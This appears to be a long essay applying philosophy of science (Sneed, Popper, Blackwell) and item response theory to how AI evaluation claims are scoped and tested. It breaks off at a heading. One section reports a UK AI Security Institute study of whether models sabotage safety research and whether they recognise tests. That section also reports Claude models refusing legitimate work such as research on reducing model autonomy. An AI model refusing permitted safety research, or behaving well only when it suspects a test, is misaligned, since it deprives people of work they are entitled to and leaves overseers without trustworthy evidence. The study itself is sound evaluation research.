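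To check whether a moving body fits F = ma, a physicist needs its acceleration, its mass and the force on it. They can calculate the acceleration from measurements of position and time, which do not depend on mechanics. By Sneed's criterion, which Stegmüller gives in *A Combined Approach to the Dynamics of Theories*, a quantity is theoretical with respect to a theory if every method of finding its value presupposes that the theory holds in some of its applications. Mass and force are theoretical in this sense with respect to Newton's mechanics, but position is not.

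Theory-laden observations usually rely on a theory other than the one being tested, as reading a thermometer relies on assumptions about mercury. Stegmüller thinks this creates no special difficulty. But measuring mass and force relies on the theory being tested, so the claim that a body obeys F = ma seems to be true whatever the body does. A trolley accelerating at 2 metres per second squared fits the law with a mass of 1 kilogram and a force of 2 newtons, and equally well with 5 kilograms and 10 newtons.

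Sneed's solution, which Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (4)* explains in plain terms, is to add constraints that link one application to another. A body must have the same mass wherever it appears, and a spring stretched by the same amount must always pull equally hard. Suppose that one spring accelerates trolley A at 2 metres per second squared and trolley B at 1, so B has twice A's mass. If a stronger spring accelerates A at 6, it must accelerate B at 3. If B accelerates at 4 instead, no choice of masses and forces fits all four results. (A physicist could still blame friction, and Stegmüller thinks that no experiment could refute the second law on its own.)

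### Is "capability" a term of this kind?

A model's underlying ability is theoretical in Sneed's sense if the only way to measure it is to assume a theory of how ability produces success. Its success rate is not theoretical, because anyone who accepts the grader can count the passes without that theory. Suppose the theory is that the odds of success equal the model's ability divided by the task's difficulty. If the model passes a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. The theory fits this result whether the model is strong or the task is easy.

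As with the trolleys, constraints give the theory content. A model must have the same ability on every task, and a task must have the same difficulty for every model. If model A passes one task 90% of the time and a second task 50% of the time, the second is nine times as difficult as the first. If model B passes the first task 50% of the time, it should pass the second 10% of the time. If B also passes the second task 50% of the time, a single ability for each model cannot explain the results.

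Evaluators have much less reason to trust their constraints than physicists, who have tested theirs for centuries. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. A model's "ability" at arithmetic may therefore not stay constant even between two versions of the same problem.

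Other definitions avoid the circle. One counts a model as capable of a task if it has done the task once, which can be checked without a theory of ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a higher standard and counts a model as capable of solving a problem if its probability of success reaches a chosen threshold. This excludes lucky guesses, and an evaluator can estimate the probability by running the model many times. But the definition applies to one problem at a time, so to say that the model is capable of algebra, someone still has to decide which problems count as algebra.

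### Examples and resemblance

According to Stegmüller (1976), in *Accidental ('Non-Substantial') Theory Change and Theory Dislodgement*, physicists specify a theory's intended applications by giving examples rather than a definition. He compares this to Wittgenstein's example of games. Nobody can list every game or state exactly what makes something a game, but we can give examples and count other activities as games if they share enough properties with most of them. Newton's examples included the solar system, the tides, pendulums and bodies falling near the Earth's surface. Later physicists could add or remove cases, but someone who dropped the solar system would no longer hold Newton's theory.

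The idea owes a lot to Thomas Kuhn. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes Kuhn's view that relations of similarity and dissimilarity determine what a term applies to. Kuhn (1977) wrote enthusiastically about the main conclusions of Stegmüller's book in *Theory-change as structure-change*.

People use AI claims in much the same way. The shop's staff could explain "customers' messages" by pointing to questions about parcels and refunds. A question about which cleaning products are safe to mix resembles these in that it comes from a customer and concerns goods the shop sells, but differs in that a wrong answer could injure someone. Stegmüller thinks this vagueness about which cases count is unavoidable and gives scientists useful flexibility. It is less welcome in a safety claim, because a customer and a developer may disagree about whether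 a case is similar enough to the examples and find out only after an accident.

### When a case does not fit

Newton hoped that his mechanics of particles would also explain light. When it could not, physicists kept the theory and concluded, following Maxwell, that light does not consist of particles and so is not a case for particle mechanics. Stegmüller thinks this was reasonable. If scientists have tried for generations to apply a theory to a case outside its original examples, they may remove the case from the theory's domain instead of counting the failure against the theory. A theory's successes and failures therefore help determine which cases it is about.

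Popper's followers, whom Stegmüller calls critical rationalists, would object that this makes a theory too easy to protect. They want scientists to state exactly which cases a theory covers and to reject the theory if it fails in one of them. Stegmüller replies that no physicist seems ever to have been willing to take that risk, and that requiring physicists to take it would force science to fit a philosopher's idea of rationality.

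His reply is a good defence of keeping Newton's laws, which physicists had used successfully for many other purposes, but it does not save the claim that the laws apply to light. Stegmüller accepts this, because he separates a theory from its empirical claim and holds that a failed application refutes the claim. The distinction matters for AI because a company deciding whether to deploy an assistant needs a true claim about it, not a fruitful way of thinking about assistants. A developer who calls a failed case "out of scope" therefore admits that the claim was false if it included that case.

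Often nobody can say whether a result contradicts a claim, because the claim doesn't specify which cases it covers. *Autodetermination in Microeconomics* (2004) describes this problem in the economic theory of demand, which doesn't specify whose purchases it is about. It might be about one person, most people, everyone, the average of a group such as 40-year-old teachers in Scottish cities, or an imaginary, perfectly rational shopper. If the theory covers everyone, a single shopper who departs from its predictions refutes it, but if it covers only people who shop as it predicts, nothing can refute it. The claim "The model reasons like a graduate student" has the same weakness until someone specifies which students and which problems.

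### Dropping the dangerous requests

Suppose the shop claims that its assistant fails on fewer than 2% of customers' messages. The true rate is 2.1%, so the claim is false. The shop then says the claim never covered dangerous requests. Routine and unusual requests make up the other 99% of messages, and failures on each kind amount to 0.9% of all messages. The failure rate is now 1.8/99, or about 1.8%, so the claim is true even though the assistant hasn't changed.

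| What the claim covers | Share of messages | Failure rate on them | Failures not covered, per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100% | 2.1% | 0 |
| All except dangerous requests | 99% | 1.8% | 30 |
| All except unusual requests | 91% | 1.3% | 90 |
| Routine requests only | 90% | 1.0% | 120 |

The new claim, which excludes dangerous requests, is weaker. It would still be true if the assistant gave a harmful answer to every dangerous request, which would raise the failure rate on all messages to 2.8%. The old claim nearly implies the new one, because if fewer than 2% of all messages fail, the rate without dangerous requests must be below 2.02%. The drop from 2.1% to 1.8% looks small only because dangerous requests are rare. If a dangerous failure does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, the new claim leaves out 94% of the harm.

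Popper thought scientists should add an assumption to save a theory from a failed prediction only if it does not make the theory less falsifiable, and preferably if it makes the theory more falsifiable. They should also judge the amended theory as a new one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling it. This met Popper's rule because they could look for the planet. Exempting Uranus from Newton's laws would have broken the rule.

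Applied strictly, the rule is too severe because it forbids every narrowing of a claim. If someone tests the assistant on messages meant for a different company, the staff should remove them, even though fewer observations could then refute the claim. Removing messages is justified only if the claim already excluded them. A scope statement published before the test is the best evidence that it did. Without one, the staff can ask people who have not seen the results which messages the claim covers.

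The staff should also apply the same standard to items the assistant passed. Suppose that a tenth of the messages in test A are arguably out of scope, and that the assistant does as well on these as on the rest. Removing them all leaves the expected failure rate at 2.1%. If the staff look only at failures and remove a tenth of those, the rate falls to 1.9% only because they did not check the passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness as a basis for correcting scores. It examined problems that a model had not solved consistently, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

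A shop that wants to exclude dangerous requests can meet Popper's rule by sending them to a member of staff. It then also claims that its filter recognises such requests, and one missed request in a test would count against that claim. If the filter catches 90% of dangerous requests and the rest are no harder than average, the assistant's dangerous failures fall from 30 to 3 per 10,000 messages. Changing only the wording of the claim leaves all 30, because customers will keep sending these requests to the assistant.

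Narrowing its scope removes all of a claim's empirical content when the only way to recognise an excluded case is that the system failed on it. For example, no failure could refute "The assistant is reliable on requests that suit it" if every failure counts as proof that the request was unsuitable.

### From an ImageNet score to image classification

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend settling the scope of a claim by repeating four steps. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. To make this manageable, they divide the conclusion into smaller inferences, three of which lead from a score to a claim about a general task.

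| Inference | What it goes from and to | Conditions that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | From the score on the test data to the expected score on new data of the same kind | The data are independent of the model, are a random sample from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | From one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks | Performance is similar on related problems and data, and scores on one measure are informative about others |
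| Conceptualization | From benchmarks to the task itself | The problem captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its categories, and the scoring reflects success |

One example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image classification. In the standard contest, a program chose among 1,000 categories, and the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers wanted to conclude that programs had become better at classifying images in general.

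The first inference is fairly well supported. The roughly 100 test images per category are enough for a precise estimate, but researchers had reused them for years and might have adapted their programs to them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set by the same method. Programs did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate programs, whereas adaptation to the old images should not have lessened over time. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the new images.

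Extrapolation works for rankings but not for scores. In one study, 16 programs kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. On newer image collections, the order remained stable but scores dropped a lot. Small distortions of an image could also cause scores to drop sharply.

The third inference is about what image classification is, so more data cannot settle it. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, although about 20% have more than one plausible label. To allow for this, the contest let a program make five guesses and counted it right if any of them matched. For a photograph of a dog in a street, a program would be counted right if it guessed the correct breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. It would be counted wrong if it guessed two closely related breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five are sensible guesses.

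Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which programs are better, but not about how often a program will be wrong elsewhere. This also narrows a claim after unfavourable evidence, but the narrowing is fair because they state openly what they have given up, and the narrower claim is a risky prediction, since the order of the programs could easily have changed on new images. That claim is enough for tracking progress or choosing between products, but not for setting a safety threshold, because the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to release.

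Concluding that something can't be done requires further conditions. In a 2017 contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.23 for predicting whether a household would suffer material hardship. Before inferring that such outcomes are unpredictable, Freiesleben and Zezulka would also require sufficiently varied models, enough data and surveys that measured the relevant facts. A claim that an AI model cannot do something dangerous needs similar support.

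### What makes a test a test of reasoning

The third inference is hardest for abilities such as reasoning, because people disagree about what reasoning is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what it takes for a test to measure such an ability.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends the causal account, on which a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the system and differences in it cause differences in scores. This is the most natural account, but it is hard to apply to language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but none for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben also thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about models' capabilities until researchers find the mechanisms behind them, because such talk helps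 people predict what models will do.

The argument-based account comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. It concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the score, and leaves open whether there is such a thing as reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure belongs to this tradition. Freiesleben objects that the account gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a network of expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. Freiesleben illustrates how to build a reasoning benchmark on this account:

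1. Start with a theory that says how reasoning relates to narrow tasks and other abilities. One candidate is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism.
2. Make a benchmark for each task, and check that separate benchmarks for the same task give similar results.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether it has the expected relations to other scores across many models. It should rise with working memory, for example, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
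4. If the results conflict with the theory, decide whether to change the benchmarks or the theory.

On this account, "reasoning" is close to being theoretical in Sneed's sense, and the expected relations play the role of his constraints. Because of these relations, the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning has some definite potential falsifiers, which is the account's main advantage. But the last step allows another way to avoid falsification. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Researchers could conclude that one of the tests is bad, or that reasoning in models does not depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben acknowledges that the second conclusion changes the meaning of "reasoning", and thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first. If researchers change the meaning, they should tell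 the public, who will still understand the word in its human sense.

The three accounts conflict less than they appear to, and Freiesleben cites proposals to combine them. A company that wants a model to fill in tax forms mainly needs evidence that the score predicts correctly completed forms, and that evidence could count under all three accounts. The network matters more when someone uses one score to support a claim about many kinds of work.

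Expected correlations can also appear for the wrong reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a statistical search for the abilities behind their scores may mostly detect differences in size. Methods from psychology ignore size, and the computer science methods the paper examines ignore measurement error. The paper combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several abilities and those abilities produce the scores, with some error.

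This model, when fitted to results from a public leaderboard, no longer had one dominant factor that served as a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method did. This is evidence that the extracted abilities do more than summarize the scores used to find them. It does not show that a factor deserves a name such as "reasoning", because the researcher has to choose the name by looking at which tests depend on the factor.

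### A model that succeeds in one format

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a more direct definition in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because a model need not have intentions as a person does. On this definition, a model that always refuses a task may still be capable of it.

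Suppose a model works out refund deadlines correctly 95% of the time when the customer's details arrive as a labelled list, but only 5% of the time when they arrive in ordinary sentences. Whether it has the capability to work out refund deadlines depends on why it fails with sentences. If it usually continues the customer's message instead of answering the question, it is not trying in the relevant sense, and its success with lists shows that it has the capability. If it attempts the calculation but uses the wrong date, it is trying and failing, so it has only the narrower capability of working out deadlines from lists.

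Evaluators could excuse any failure by saying the model was not trying, just as they could by calling the case out of scope, so they need evidence besides the wrong answer. They can read the failed responses to see which task the model attempted. They can also add a sentence explaining the task, or a worked example, and see whether the success rate jumps on new messages. If a small hint is enough, the model probably already had the ability. After extensive extra training, it would be harder to tell whether the training had revealed an ability or created one.

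The threshold definition in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* does not refer to trying. With a threshold of 90%, the model counts as capable of solving the problem when it is written as a list, but not when it is written as sentences. The definition is clear, but it doesn't determine whether the model is capable of solving the problem independent of its format.

Which result matters for a practical decision depends on the intended use. If customers' details arrive as lists 10% of the time, the model will get 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 5%, or 14%, of deadlines right, and the shop should not use it as it stands. A program that turned every message into a list might solve the problem. But if the task were planning a cyberattack, a 95% success rate in one format would be alarming, because an attacker could use that format every time.

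### Test scenarios and real use

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared its test scenarios with real use. The study tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5, would sabotage AI safety research if they worked as research assistants inside a leading AI company. A second AI model ran each scenario, playing the user and inventing the responses from the assistant's software tools.

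A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so Souly and colleagues collected records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in their simulation. This let them separate differences between the test and real use in the environment (unconvincing users or tools, for example) from differences in the task itself.

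The environment was convincing on ordinary tasks. When Claude models had to pick which of two records came from a test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, and the models often remarked that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

Souly and colleagues argue that it may do little harm if a model recognises a test by its task. If companies really give models such sensitive work, models will be just as suspicious of it in real use, so the test will still be representative. This holds as long as the work and the suspicion stay the same. But if such work became routine, models might stop suspecting a test, and might then stop behaving well if their good behaviour depended on that suspicion.

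No sabotage was confirmed. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample of them judged every case in the sample a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with tasks such as research meant to reduce models' autonomy. A refusal is not sabotage, but it leaves little evidence of how the model would have done the work.

Handling refusals can also mean dropping cases after seeing the result. The model running a scenario could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the assistant refused or said it suspected a test. Counting only the final attempt would hide what happened in the earlier ones. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between results from the last attempt, from any attempt and on average across attempts, and state which they are reporting.

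The researchers note several limits on their conclusion. A model might sabotage research only when very confident of escaping detection, or only in response to a trigger they did not test. They tested a limited set of research tasks, and sabotaging safety research is only one way a model could cause harm. Future models may also recognise the scenarios more easily. The researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so they were less likely to notice suspicion or a hidden plan in that model.

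The comparison with real use is narrower than the claim about AI companies, because the records came from the institute's own staff and a single model, Sonnet 4.5. There is some evidence that one behaviour, refusing to help, also occurs outside the simulation. While the researchers were preparing the study, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format descriptions of the test scenarios, saying it did not want to assist with research involving deception. They saw only two such refusals in their own work, too few to show how often this happens.

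## Statistical measures of how informative a test is

The best-known statistical measure of how much a test item contributes comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It describes each system by its ability, θ, and each item by two numbers. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a system passes the item half the time, and the discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. In the usual version, the chance of passing is

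P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If an item's discrimination, a, is 1, a system whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a system two units above passes it 88% of the time. A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by finding the values that best fit a table of which systems passed which items.

An item's information measures how much its result helps to locate a system's ability:

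I = a²P(1 − P).

As ability increases, the chance P of passing an item rises at a rate of aP(1 − P), and the pass-or-fail result has a variance of P(1 − P). The item's information is the square of that rate divided by the variance. If items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

| Chance that the system passes each item | Information per item (a = 1) | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
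|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

An item that a system passes half the time carries about 13 times as much information about it as an item it passes 98% of the time. This is why saturated benchmarks, on which the best systems score close to the maximum, stop distinguishing between those systems. If one model is half a unit more able than another, it passes 62% of the items that the weaker model passes 50% of the time, and a test of 100 such items will often detect the difference. On items that the weaker model passes 98% of the time, the stronger one passes 98.8%, a difference that 100 items will rarely detect.

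A saturated benchmark can still precisely measure how often a system handles requests like those in the benchmark. With 100 items, the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%, but only 1.4 points when it is 98%. Hard items are more useful for determining which of two strong systems is better.

An item's difficulty determines which systems it is informative about, but not its total information. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that an item's information, summed over the whole ability scale, always equals its discrimination parameter, *a*.

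### Choosing the most informative items

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item information to give each model its own test. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks. Their program then gives a new model the item with the most information at the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate and repeats, so a model that keeps passing gets harder items.

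They tried this on six models at between 61 and 94 stages of each model's training. To check whether the results meant anything beyond one benchmark, they used them to predict a model's rank on a second benchmark for the same ability. These are the averages with 50 items per benchmark:

| | Random items, share correct | Random items, estimated ability | Chosen items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
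| Error in predicted rank | 15.2 places | 11.1 places | 8.8 places |
| Fluctuation from one training stage to the next | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Correlation between result and training progress | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Estimating ability instead of counting correct answers produced most of the gain in prediction, and choosing the items produced most of the gain in stability. The method's advantage in predicting ranks was smaller with 500 items, with an error of 8.3 places compared with 9.1 for the baseline. The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in the sets it chose.

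Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same method to six safety benchmarks, treating a safe response as a pass. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts, six prompts chosen adaptively for each model ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. The advantage was smaller or absent on the other benchmarks. Random prompts did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench about 556 random questions gave a correlation of 0.90, while 3,000 adaptively chosen questions gave only 0.82.

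The AIR-Bench result shows that a few items can be informative about a ranking while covering little of the benchmark. Six prompts can represent at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories, or 2%. They can still reproduce the ranking because models that are safer on some prompts tend to be safer on others. Using only these prompts could save a lot of money for a company that wants to know which of ten models is safest on the benchmark as a whole, but a regulator would probably learn nothing from them about whether one of those models helps with a particular kind of fraud.

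When Spagliardi and colleagues select a fixed subset of prompts for all models, they also discard prompts whose results barely vary between models. With at most 82 models per benchmark, these are prompts on which every model gave the same kind of response. Such a prompt can't help rank those models, but a new model might fail it, and that failure could refute a claim that the new model never does what the prompt asks.

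### A scale that depends on the systems tested

Item information is always information about θ, which is part of the theory and which no one has measured independently. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to set both by convention. An ability of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, but the ratio of 13 is unaffected because it compares two items for the same system.

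Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their difficulty and discrimination estimates also depend on which models they tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts. Hofmann and colleagues note that if none of the original models solved a group of items, the program gives all those items the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates can't be used to identify which items would best test a new, stronger model. They recommend updating the estimates regularly.

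Estimated abilities can also look more precise than the data justify. On a set of 1,000 red-teaming prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that was safe on 99.9% of the prompts failed only one, so its exact estimate depends heavily on that one response and on the assumed shape of the curve.

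The most questionable assumption is that a single ability explains all the results. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. The shop's assistant passes 99% of routine requests and 70% of dangerous ones. If all items have the same discrimination, a dangerous request carries 0.21/0.0099, or about 21 times, as much information as a routine one, so a program choosing items for this assistant would pick something like test B. That choice is sensible if one ability determines how well the assistant handles both kinds of request, but if they take different abilities, the program will have discarded every item that could show a problem with parcels.

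### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

If difficulty is a scale, we can ask how well a benchmark covers it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) places every item on a line from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and gives each the same weight. A model's expected score is then the average, over all items, of its success rate at each item's difficulty. Changing the difficulty of the items can therefore change the score even if the model stays the same.

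A difference in difficulty between the benchmark and the intended use can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model X passes 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and model Y passes 90% and 60%. On a benchmark with 90% easy items, X scores 89.5% and Y scores 87%. If the intended use consists of easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, X will succeed on 67.5% of them and Y on 75%.

Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement, counted as weight multiplied by distance, that would turn one distribution into the other. If the easy items are at 0.2 and the hard ones at 0.8, then 40% of the weight has to move a distance of 0.6, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

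Their first theorem limits the damage such a mismatch can do. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. Then the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap in the intended use by at most

L × (Wasserstein distance).

In the example, Y goes from 5 points behind X on the easy items to 20 points ahead on the hard ones. If the gap changes steadily, it changes by 25 points over a distance of 0.6, so L is about 0.42. The limit is then 0.42 × 0.24, or 10 points, which equals the actual shift from 2.5 points behind to 7.5 ahead. A lead of more than 10 points on the benchmark could not have been reversed. In practice an evaluator has to guess L, because nobody knows the models' success rates at difficulties with no items.

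Another of their theorems concerns the gaps in difficulty between neighbouring benchmark items. Suppose a developer tests a model before and after extra training that improved it only on tasks within a certain range of difficulty. If that range is no wider than the largest gap, it may fit entirely inside the gap. The model's chance of passing each item is then unchanged, so the results have the same distribution before and after. No statistical test can then detect the improvement better than an alarm that goes off at random, however many times the developer reruns the benchmark. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough reruns will reveal the improvement on that item.

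This is a worst-case result, since training that helps at one difficulty will usually also help a little on slightly easier and harder items. The second half of the theorem is reassuring only if someone examines the items one by one, because a 20-point improvement on a single item out of 500 raises the overall score by only 0.04 points.

### Twenty-five benchmarks and three extra items

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For most of them they ran 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, and for the agent benchmarks they used published results. They then compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulties. They prove that an even spread is the safest default when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ. Ten benchmarks were at a distance of 0.10 or more from it, and eight had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. The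 two problems often occur separately:

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (school mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (school mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| ScienceQA (science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

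Small benchmarks naturally have larger gaps. But ScienceQA has the worst distance of the 25 benchmarks even though it has the most items, because its items are concentrated in part of the scale.

To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items until the new versions had about the right difficulty. They estimated difficulty by having the original models attempt the items, and experts reviewed the final versions. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%, with an average of 32.7%. The average would have been 35.1% if every new item had landed exactly in the middle of a gap. Three items barely change a score, so the benefit is for developers who look at results by difficulty.

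A separate experiment removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to spread item difficulty more evenly, then ranked the 12 models on the remaining items. The average correlation between the ranking on one benchmark and the ranking on the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. Much of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. This is modest evidence that a ranking generalizes better when the items cover the difficulty scale evenly.

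How evenly a benchmark's items are spread depends on how the scale is drawn. Sun and colleagues set each benchmark's easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1. A benchmark with only moderately easy items can therefore look evenly spread, and the measure cannot show a gap above the hardest item, where a saturated benchmark most needs new items. Adding one much harder item would push the others closer together on the scale and open a large gap, so the benchmark would look worse by this measure even though it had become more useful for strong models. The measure also covers only difficulty, so a set of arithmetic problems could span the whole scale without including any geometry.

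### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure that does not require an ability scale. Before the test, an evaluator states a question the test is meant to help answer and the probability of each possible answer. The test's expected information gain is the evaluator's uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty afterward, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Statisticians often measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally probable answers.

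Suppose the shop's staff think the assistant is equally likely to fail on 1% or 30% of dangerous requests. Test A includes three such requests. If the assistant passes all three, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 26%. If it fails exactly one, that probability rises to 94%. Averaged over all possible results, 0.62 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty remain, so test A's expected information gain is 0.38 bits. The staff can do the same calculation for a second question, whether the assistant fails on 1% or 3% of routine requests.

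| Question | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fail on 1% or 30% of dangerous requests? | 0.38 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Does it fail on 1% or 3% of routine requests? | 0.62 bits | 0 bits | 0.31 bits |

If the two answers are independent, the gains add up, so someone who wants to answer both questions gets about 1.0 bits from A or B and 1.3 from C. Of these measures, this one comes closest to combining detection and coverage, because a test gains bits both by exposing failures and by including the right kinds of request.

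Measuring information in bits requires the evaluator to supply the questions and the starting probabilities. Severity does not require starting probabilities, but it also applies only to a stated claim. The number of bits also does not reflect the consequences of the answer. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 3% one on parcel enquiries can yield as many bits as finding out whether the assistant gives dangerous advice a third of the time.

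### Blackwell's ordering

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell avoided both problems by not using a single number. In Blackwell's ordering, one test is at least as informative as another only if it is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the starting probabilities and stakes. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone with the first test's results could imitate the second test's results by discarding data or adding random noise.

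A test with 300 dangerous requests is therefore at least as informative as one with 100, since one can ignore 200 of the results. A test with a perfect grader is at least as informative as the same test with a grader that reverses one verdict in ten, since one can reverse a tenth of the perfect grader's verdicts at random. But the ordering does not rank any two of the shop's three tests. A is better than C for decisions about routine requests, because it has 270 of them and C has 100, but C is better for decisions about dangerous requests. B is the best of the three for decisions about dangerous requests, but it is useless for decisions about other requests.

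Popper's subclass relation ranks two claims only if one rules out everything the other does, much as Blackwell's ordering ranks two tests only if one can do everything the other can. Both leave many pairs unranked. Ranking every pair with a number requires choosing probabilities, either Popper's logical probabilities for claims or Lindley's starting probabilities for tests. The number has to agree with the ordering wherever the ordering applies, but the ranking of all other pairs depends on the probabilities chosen.

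"Every decision" is arguably too strict a requirement, because it includes decisions nobody will ever face. If the shop only has to decide whether to let the assistant answer dangerous requests, and that decision depends only on the assistant's failure rate on those requests, then B ranks above C, and C above A. Limiting the decisions this way makes more tests comparable, but the shop has to settle what it wants to know.

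### Standard errors for the three tests

Standard errors show how much the choice of claim matters. For a single kind of request with failure rate p and n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the overall rate, one multiplies each kind's standard error by its share of the traffic, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. In percentage points, this gives:

| Failure rate to estimate | Test A | Test B | Test C |
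|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 0.80 | cannot estimate | 0.94 |
| Routine requests | 0.6 | cannot estimate | 1.0 |
| Unusual requests | 5.8 | cannot estimate | 3.0 |
| Dangerous requests | 26 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Test A is best for estimating the overall rate but almost worthless for dangerous requests, because its three items on them can only give an estimate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. B has the smallest error for dangerous requests but can't estimate anything else. C is always close to the best test, so it would be a reasonable choice for staff who have not settled on a claim.

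Even for the overall rate, a different mix of items would give a more precise estimate than test A. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the estimate is most precise when the number of items of each kind is proportional to its share of the traffic multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate for that kind. This factor increases with the failure rate, up to a rate of one half. With 300 items, the best mix is 222 routine requests, 67 unusual ones and 11 dangerous ones, which lowers the standard error from 0.80 to 0.70 points. The best test for estimating a rate across all traffic therefore over-represents the requests on which the assistant often fails.

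The same rule can account for harm. If a dangerous failure counts as much as 100 ordinary ones and the staff want to estimate the total harm, the best mix is 47 routine requests, 14 unusual ones and 239 dangerous ones. The rule therefore gives a test close to A for one purpose and close to B for another. To use it, the staff need rough failure rates from a pilot test, and they still have to decide how bad each kind of failure is.

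### Predicting success on new tasks

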